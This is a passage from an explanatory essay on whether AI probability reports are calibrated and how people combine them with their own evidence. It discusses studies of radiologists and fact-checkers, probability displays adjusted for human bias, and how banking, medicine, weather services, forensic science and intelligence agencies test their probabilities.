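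The researchers looked for the problem in 15,063 judgments by 471 people, who dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed incomes. In all four tasks, people's confidence moved with the AI's, as the theory assumes, and seeing the AI's confidence improved their judgments. But they did better than the AI alone only in recognising cities, the task where the monotone pattern held best. This fits the theory, though the tasks differed in other ways that might explain the result.

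*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) followed this up with an experiment on 703 people. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile. The player then saw the AI's probability that the card was red, which was perfectly calibrated by design, and could change the guess.

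In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that players would tend to err in the same direction as the AI. If the pile had more red cards than the AI's figure implied, black cards were more likely to be shown, and vice versa. A second group saw random cards, and a third saw cards biased the opposite way. When their first guess was the less likely colour, players in the second and third groups were at least 15 percentage points more likely than those in the first to switch to the more likely one. The AI was perfectly calibrated for all three groups, so calibration alone did not determine how much it helped. But the groups also saw different cards, so the gap isn't due only to how well the AI's numbers suited the players.

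A fourth group provided a cleaner test because it saw cards chosen in the same way as the first group's. The only change was that the researchers had recalibrated the AI within levels of player confidence, using data from 302 other people. This raised the share of good final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The evidence for this gain was strong among players whose first guess was already good and weak among the others. The recalibration removed less than half of the largest conflict between the two sets of confidence levels, so a more thorough correction might help more.

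### What calibration leaves out

Jessica Hullman argues that the claim that calibration is enough for good decisions is nearly a tautology, because it assumes the user will decide from the prediction alone. If that were true, an organisation could automate the decision. Organisations often keep a doctor or an engineer involved because they expect her to have knowledge the model lacks, or to notice when the model's assumptions no longer hold. Hullman leaves open whether experts have such knowledge as often as people believe.

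Her other objection is about accountability. A doctor may have to show that she could not have made a better decision for a particular patient with the information available. Calibration can't show this, because several calibrated models can give the same patient different probabilities. Similarly, if the inspector had heard a creak and ignored it, a certificate showing that 30% of bridges reported as 30% likely to be dangerous are in fact dangerous would be a poor defence.

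### Averages and double counting

Averaging the inspector's probability with the AI's can give the wrong probability even if both are calibrated. In the example of 400 old and new, coastal and inland bridges from the section on groups, suppose the AI knows only a bridge's location and the inspector knows only its age. For an old coastal bridge, the AI reports 40% and the inspector 50%, but 60% of such bridges are dangerous. Any average of the two reports is at most 50%. The correct probability is higher than either report because the AI and the inspector each have evidence of danger that the other lacks.

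Gallow, in *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, proves that the problem is general. Let A be the AI's probability and B the inspector's. Suppose she wants to believe A if she learns only A, to believe B if she learns only B, and to believe αA + βB if she learns both, where the weights α and β are positive and sum to 1. Averaging over what B might be when A = a gives

a = αa + β × E[B | A = a], and therefore E[B | A = a] = a.

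In the same way, E[A | B = b] = b. It follows that E[AB] = E[A²] = E[B²], so

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] − 2E[AB] + E[B²] = 0.

The two sources must therefore always agree. If they might disagree, she has to give up at least one of the three rules. Gallow suggests she might stop deferring to either source on its own, or let one override the other. Overriding makes sense if one source has all the information the other has, but not if the AI knows the location and the inspector knows the age.

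When the AI and the person share evidence, the opposite mistake is possible: the person may count that evidence twice. Suppose a new version of the AI analyses sound recordings and correctly reports 10% for the silent bridges in the first example. The inspector also notices the silence and, unaware that the AI has already allowed for it, multiplies the odds by 7/27 again, which gives 2.8%. The board, with its 5% threshold, would then leave the bridge open when it should close it.

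Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found professionals making this mistake. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the assessments with the combined opinion of five senior radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their assessments on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

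The radiologists did move their own probabilities towards the AI's. Their assessments improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. In the model that best explained this, the radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, and they treated those probabilities as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers show that the AI would still have helped if the radiologists had made only the first error. Ignoring the shared evidence can make a radiologist do worse with the AI than without it.

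The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should leave most cases to either the radiologist or the AI alone. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, Moehring suggested training an AI to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. Developers could also list the evidence behind each report, so that the inspector would know whether it included the creak.

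People can also put too much weight on their own evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people online calibrated probabilities from GPT-4o to help them judge whether statements were true. When the AI was nearly certain, people who saw its probability made more mistakes than they would have by following the AI. They gave the AI's figures about the right weight but overrated their own information. At least 7.7% of their mistakes came from combining the two badly.

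Elga argues against assuming that you are probably right when you disagree with someone whose judgment is as good as yours. Suppose you and a friend are equally good at judging who won a horse race. If you could assume that you were probably right whenever you disagreed, you could conclude from enough disagreements that you were the better judge, without ever checking a result. For the same reason, an inspector who often disagrees with an AI should compare both records with what the engineers found.

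The fact-checking results make a stronger case for automation as models improve. The researchers estimated that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best combination of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. But most people know little about a random factual statement beyond what a good model knows, so the estimate is less relevant to people with information the model may lack, such as a bridge inspector on site.

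### How people respond to an AI's confidence

If an AI gives no probability, people have to guess how reliable its answers are, and they tend to guess too high. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people with answers from three older models, including GPT-3.5. Participants read each answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that it was correct. Their estimates separated correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants couldn't see, had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78.

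Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". So if a chatbot reports a probability of 60% and adds three reassuring paragraphs, its user may believe the probability is higher than 60%.

Showing people a model's confidence helps only if that confidence is accurate. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people reasoning questions and let them revise their answers after seeing a model's. At first, people overestimated their own accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points across the two versions of the experiment, but it also raised their overconfidence, by 4.2 points if they saw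 only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's stated confidence. Adding the stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. All the models were overconfident, so showing their confidence passed some of that overconfidence on to users.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After a first attempt, participants saw a scripted AI's suggestion, which the researchers had labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. Half of the suggestions were correct.

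| Confidence label | Puzzles | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched: right with high confidence, or wrong with low | 8 | +20 points |
| Mismatched: right with low confidence, or wrong with high | 7 | +2 points |

The other five suggestions had medium confidence. The researchers call the matched labels "calibrated", but these labels meet a much stricter standard because they separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. When a calibrated AI reports 80%, it is wrong a fifth of the time, and the experiment would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated. The mismatched labels are always misleading. The result shows that people act on confidence labels and benefit from informative ones, but it doesn't measure the benefit of making an ordinary AI calibrated.

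Showing low confidence in a correct suggestion was particularly harmful. The researchers measured how often people rejected correct advice, using an index that is above 1 when rejection is more common than acceptance. The index was 0.54 for the matched labels and 6.29 for the mismatched ones. Everyone saw the puzzles in the same order, and the two kinds of label appeared with different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

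### Should the display correct for human bias?

If people misread probabilities, a developer could change the displayed number so that they end up with the right impression. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tried this using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In that theory, people treat a probability p as if it were

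w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Lower values of γ mean more distortion, with people overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. The researchers applied the approximate inverse of this function to calibrated probabilities. If people treat 90% as 80%, for instance, the display shows 90% when the true figure is 80%.

The study compared five displays in two tasks, one about rain and one about loans. Calibration by itself barely changed the correlation between the AI's predictions and people's actions. Calibration plus the correction raised it significantly in both tasks. People's stated trust in the AI was about the same with either display.

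This is evidence that the correction changes behaviour, but a higher correlation with the AI's predictions doesn't necessarily mean lower losses. The correction would also mislead anyone who uses the number in a calculation. With γ = 0.69, the display would show an 8% risk as about 3%. A person who acts on instinct might then respond to the 3% as she should to 8%, but the bridge board would compare 3% with its 5% threshold and leave the bridge open.

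Other experiments also seem to favour adjusted probabilities. Fregosi and colleagues cite 2022 work by Vodrahalli and colleagues, which found that people can sometimes do better when an AI appears more confident than it should. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) found a benefit from making an AI appear less confident than it should. In that experiment, 300 novices estimated the chance that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time and displayed cautious probabilities, well-calibrated ones (mostly near 0 or 100%), or none at all, and then worked alone.

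Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured by the reliability term of the Brier score, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. They had learned to give less extreme answers, but their accuracy improved no more than other people's. This result is about what people learn and later use without the AI. A medical school might use cautious probabilities for training, but a doctor using the AI to decide about a patient needs to know the actual risk.

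The two adjustments go in opposite directions, which is a problem for any general-purpose AI fact-finder because the right distortion depends on the user, the task and whether the aim is to decide or to learn. A user who discovers the distortion may also start correcting for it, which would make the display wrong for her too. Fregosi and colleagues warn that exaggerated confidence could worsen people's mistakes when the stakes are high.

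Some experimental evidence supports reporting probabilities plainly. In the fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues found that when people made the final decision, showing them the AI's exact calibrated probability was the best policy. However, they only compared ways of revealing or withholding detail and did not test deliberate distortions.

A developer can help people act on a probability without changing it. If the board enters its costs, the software can show the 8% alongside the expected costs of closing the bridge (0.92) and leaving it open (1.52). This guards against arithmetic errors, and anyone can still check the original figure against outcomes.

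### Numbers and words

Some people find words like "likely" easier than percentages, which is partly why Fregosi and colleagues used labels. They noted that one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium. That disagreement is an argument against labels, because a user who sees only "high confidence" can't tell which meaning the developer intended.

Words do convey whether confidence is higher or lower. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were least confident in answers that began "I am not sure", more confident with "somewhat sure" and most confident with "sure". When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help much if the user has no better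 one, and people's own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right only 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

Sometimes a few broad categories are enough. The fact-checking study found that a three-level "stoplight" worked about as well as exact probabilities. Each level was expressed as a probability, so the result is about the number of levels, not the wording. The study counted both kinds of mistake equally, which puts the threshold at 50%. Three levels can separate the clear cases from the doubtful ones around that point. The bridge board would need a boundary at 5%, and the footbridge council would need one at 20%. Neither could use the label "unlikely" if it covered everything from 2% to 25%, because that range includes both boundaries.

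We can test whether "unlikely" is calibrated only after someone specifies how often unlikely claims should turn out true, as official scales of probability words do. An AI fact-finder that serves many users should therefore always give the probability as a number. It can add a word for readers who want one, as long as the word has a fixed meaning and the explanation doesn't sound more certain than the number.

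## What do fields that already rely on probabilities require?

Banking has the strictest requirements. European law requires banks that use their own risk models to compare predictions with outcomes every year and raise the predictions if they stay too low. Medicine has detailed advice on testing calibration but leaves much of it to researchers. US intelligence agencies have an official scale of probabilities, but the directive that sets it doesn't require anyone to check the scale against events.

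| Field | Comparison | Cases | How often | If the result is poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Predicted risks with patients' outcomes | Commonly at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without | No fixed schedule | Researchers recalibrate or refit the model |
| Banking (EU) | Predicted default rates with actual ones | All eligible customers in each rating grade | At least yearly | The bank investigates and, if defaults stay high, raises its estimates |
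| Weather | Forecast probabilities with the weather | Nearly every forecast | Continuously | Forecasters adjust later forecasts |
| US intelligence | Reports with standards of analysis | Selected reports | Periodically | Agencies use the findings in training |
| Forensic science | Likelihood ratios with samples of known origin | Depends on the method | Before use in casework | The laboratory improves the method or limits its use |

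### Medicine's four levels

Doctors use risk models to estimate, for example, how likely a hospital patient is to get worse. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016), Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall share of patients with the outcome |
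| Weak | In addition, the predictions are not too extreme or too moderate overall |
| Moderate | Among patients with a predicted risk of p, a share p have the outcome |
| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of the characteristics the model uses |

Moderate calibration is the ordinary definition of calibration. To test for weak calibration, researchers fit a curve with only two parameters:

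observed odds = A × (predicted odds)^b.

A weakly calibrated model has A = 1 and b = 1. The exponent b is called the calibration slope, and a value below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With A = 1 and b = 0.5, for instance, a prediction of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) corresponds to observed odds of 1 to 7, or a true share of 12.5%. The AI that assessed 1,000 bridges in the first section is calibrated at the mean level, because its average report was exactly right, but not at the weak level, because its reports were too extreme.

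Van Calster and colleagues argue that strong calibration exists only in "utopia". It would require a model with the right mathematical form, including every interaction between patients' characteristics, and with error-free estimates. But models fitted to limited data tend to make predictions that are too extreme. Errors in measuring patients' characteristics are another problem because they can differ between hospitals.

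Testing for strong calibration is also impractical. In one simulation, four patient characteristics with three values each gave 81 combinations. Even a model with the correct form, developed on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000, gave visibly wrong risks for some combinations. The results were nearly perfect only with 10 million patients in each set. Testing an AI fact-finder for strong calibration is even less practical, because a language model's input is a whole prompt, which may never occur twice.

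The researchers recommend aiming for moderate calibration, and warn that pursuing the strong kind leads to overly complex models that fit noise. They prove a special case of the guarantee for calibrated reports: a moderately calibrated model is never worse for decisions than treating everyone or treating nobody. Their measure is net benefit, which at a decision threshold of t is

share of true positives − share of false positives × t/(1 − t).

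At the bridge board's 5% threshold, acting on the AI's reports for the 1,000 bridges has a net benefit of 0.095, compared with 0.107 for closing every bridge. The board would do better to close them all, as the costs showed earlier. Neither mean nor weak calibration rules out such harm.

### How medical researchers test and report calibration

Van Calster and colleagues advise at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without to estimate the calibration slope, and 200 of each to draw a full calibration curve. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider these figures only a starting point. They prefer to calculate the sample size for each model from the precision required, the expected share of patients with the outcome and the spread of the predictions.

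One example is a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse. To estimate its calibration slope with a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide, a study would need 949 patients, including about 408 who get worse. Measuring how well the model ranks patients would require only 347 patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) similarly found that one study needed 531 patients with the outcome.

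With 949 patients, simulated calibration curves for a perfectly calibrated model still varied by about 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range. Riley and colleagues consider this reasonably precise and say that, at a minimum, the curve should be precise near the thresholds doctors use. Even a five-point spread would be too wide for the bridge board's 5% threshold.

Many medical studies fall short of this advice, and reporting guidelines are meant to make the shortcomings visible. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides a checklist of 27 main items for studies of prediction models. Researchers who follow it justify their sample size, name the measures they used for calibration and other aspects of performance, and give results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They also describe any recalibration and explain how the test setting differs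 from the development setting.

The checklist covers only what researchers report and sets no pass mark for calibration. Collins and colleagues say it isn't a tool for judging a study's quality, and they avoid calling any model "validated" because performance depends on where and when people use the model. Riley and colleagues point out that the covid-19 model did well on 8,239 patients in London before vaccines and other changes in care, which is a reason to test it again.

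When a model fails in a new setting, the fix depends on the level of calibration it lacks. Shifting all the predictions up or down corrects their average. Adjusting the slope as well gives weak calibration, and moderate calibration may require refitting the whole model.

### Banks test their predictions every year

Many large banks use their own models to estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year. These estimates help determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors have good reason to check them, because a bank that predicts too few defaults can hold less capital.

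Article 185 of the EU's capital rules, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), requires banks to compare predicted and actual default rates regularly for each rating grade. A rating grade is a group of borrowers with similar risk. If the actual rate is outside the expected range, banks must analyse why. They must update the comparison and analysis at least once a year, keep their methods consistent over time, and allow for business cycles. If defaults continue to exceed predictions, they must revise their estimates upwards.

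The European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019) describe the Jeffreys test, a common statistical test for the banks it supervises. Suppose D of the N customers in a rating grade default during the year. The test represents uncertainty about the grade's true default rate with a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the probability, under this distribution, that the true rate is no higher than the bank predicted. A low p-value is evidence that the bank underestimated the risk.

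For example, suppose a bank predicts a 1% default rate for 1,000 customers, so it expects 10 defaults. With 15 defaults the p-value is about 0.06, and with 16 it is about 0.04, which is below the conventional 5% level. If the true rate were 1.5%, the bank would see 16 or more defaults only about 43% of the time. A single year's result can easily miss an error of this size, as can a calibration test of an AI. The test also assumes that defaults are independent, although a recession can cause many at once.

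Banks run the test on each grade as well as the whole portfolio, because errors in different grades can cancel out in the average. They also compare how well the model ranks borrowers now with how well it did when they developed it. They must report how many customers they left out of the tests, for instance because of outdated ratings, and how often staff overrode the model.

The ECB's *Guide to internal models* (2026) says that banks should set numerical thresholds for back-testing, ranking, overrides and stability. They should investigate any breach and, if necessary, take measures such as recalibrating or changing the model. Senior management must hear about breaches and progress in fixing them. For important rating systems, the ECB expects a more thorough validation at least every three years. Validation staff need their own access to the data so that they can challenge the people who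 built the model.

The ECB's *Instructions for supervised entities on how to complete the form* (2024) require the largest banks to report validation results to supervisors for all their approved models of credit and market risk. But the rules set no universal limit on calibration error, and the ECB says it takes the weaknesses of statistical tests into account, particularly with small samples.

### Weather forecasts and forensic evidence

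Weather services have much more data than banks and get it sooner. They routinely check forecasts against observations, publish the scores and use reliability diagrams to find errors. A service that gives a daily chance of rain for 100 towns has 36,500 outcomes after a year, though they aren't all independent because neighbouring towns often get the same rain. If it rains only 60% of the times the service forecast a 70% chance, the service can correct later forecasts and soon see whether the correction worked.

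Forensic scientists face a different problem, because a jury must combine their evidence with everything else it has heard. Many therefore report a likelihood ratio. For two voice recordings, this is the probability of the evidence if both come from the same speaker, divided by its probability if they come from different speakers. The jury multiplies its prior odds, based on the rest of the evidence, by this ratio, just as the inspector multiplied the AI's odds when she heard a creak.

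A likelihood ratio of 1,000 turns prior odds of 1 to 10,000 into odds of 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. With prior odds of 1 to 10, the same evidence gives odds of 100 to 1, or about 99%. The scientist doesn't have to decide how strong the rest of the case is.

Laboratories can test whether likelihood ratios are calibrated by using pairs of samples of known origin. A ratio of 1,000 should be 1,000 times as common among pairs from the same source as among pairs from different sources. If half the same-source pairs give this ratio, only one in 2,000 different-source pairs should, so checking large ratios takes many comparisons.

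A likelihood ratio stays correct when only the base rate changes, so an AI fact-finder could report one and let users combine it with their own prior odds. But this works only when the alternatives are clearly defined and the reference population is known.

### Intelligence analysis has a scale but no score

US intelligence agencies must express likelihood in fixed terms. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, gives two sets of terms for seven probability ranges.

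| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The ranges happen to suit both the bridge board and the footbridge council, whose thresholds of 5% and 20% fall on boundaries. A user with a 10% threshold couldn't tell what to do about a "very unlikely" defect. The scale also has no term for a risk of one in a thousand.

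Under the directive, analysts should make the most accurate judgments they can and not avoid difficult ones for fear of being wrong. It states that clear language makes it possible to assess accuracy later, but it doesn't require agencies to count how many of their "likely" judgments came true. Agencies instead review selected reports against the standards, which cover matters such as sourcing, argument and the treatment of alternatives. They use the results to improve training, and ODNI reports its own findings to Congress. A report could do well in this kind of review even if its probabilities were badly calibrated.

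van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, questions whether the scale that reviewers use to rate reports is reliable and valid. Percentages aren't a new idea in this field, either. An article from the CIA describes an experiment in January 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency added them to two of its main series of reports.

### What rules for AI require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to declare that level, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to include this information and, where appropriate, to describe performance for specific groups of people. As adopted in 2024, neither article mentions calibration or sets a numerical limit. A provider could declare the share of answers that are correct without showing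 whether events given an 8% probability happen about 8% of the time. The Act leaves technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for writing.

These duties don't automatically apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use. The ECB notes that the Act could affect banks' internal models because assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Such a model would already face yearly calibration tests under banking law.

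The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations show their systems are valid and reliable, but it sets no limit on calibration error. The US Food and Drug Administration has a useful approach for products that change often. Its guidance lets the manufacturer of an AI medical device submit a plan describing future changes, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

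### What carries over to a general-purpose AI

Much of what banks do would work for an AI fact-finder. A developer can set thresholds before testing, state the consequences of a breach, and give independent testers access to the data. It should also be able to report the cases it excluded, because models sometimes fail to give a probability for the questions that are hardest for them. High override rates could show where users have information the AI lacks or wrongly distrust it. Testers can also borrow medicine's practice of comparing against simple policies, such as closing every bridge or closing none.

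The one-sided test of default rates, which catches only underestimates, would be a poor model for testing an AI's probabilities. Overestimating defaults makes a bank hold more capital, which supervisors can tolerate. But when an AI fact-finder estimates the probability that a bridge is dangerous, errors in both directions do harm. An overestimate can lead people to close a sound bridge, and an underestimate can lead them to leave a dangerous one open. The test would also catch the opposite errors if the claim were reworded from "the bridge is dangerous" to "the bridge is safe."

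Banks also depend on asking the same question about every customer, which is whether they will default within a year. Under *Article 180 Requirements specific to PD estimation*, banks base their estimates of the probability of default on long-run averages of one-year default rates. An AI fact-finder may answer thousands of different questions once each, so testers have to decide which questions to group together before they can calculate any rate.

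The bigger obstacle is time. A bank waits a year to see which customers default, and the ECB allows up to another year to complete the validation. On that schedule, a developer that replaced its model every four months could release six new versions before it finished testing the first one's forecasts.

Developers can avoid some of this delay by testing each new version on past cases with known outcomes before they release it. A plan like those for medical devices could set the questions, thresholds and consequences in advance. Testers would have to keep the questions private and replace them regularly.

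When a bank makes a material change to its model, the ECB accepts tests limited to what the change affects, provided they cover both direct and indirect effects. Retraining a language model can affect its confidence on any subject, so a new version needs the full set of tests even if the developer meant to improve only its coding ability.

A road authority that asks an AI the same question about every bridge is in much the same position as a bank. It could use one version of the model for several years and test the model's probabilities every year, separately for each level of risk. Unlike a bank, which learns about defaults without looking for them, it would also need to inspect a random sample of the bridges it leaves open.
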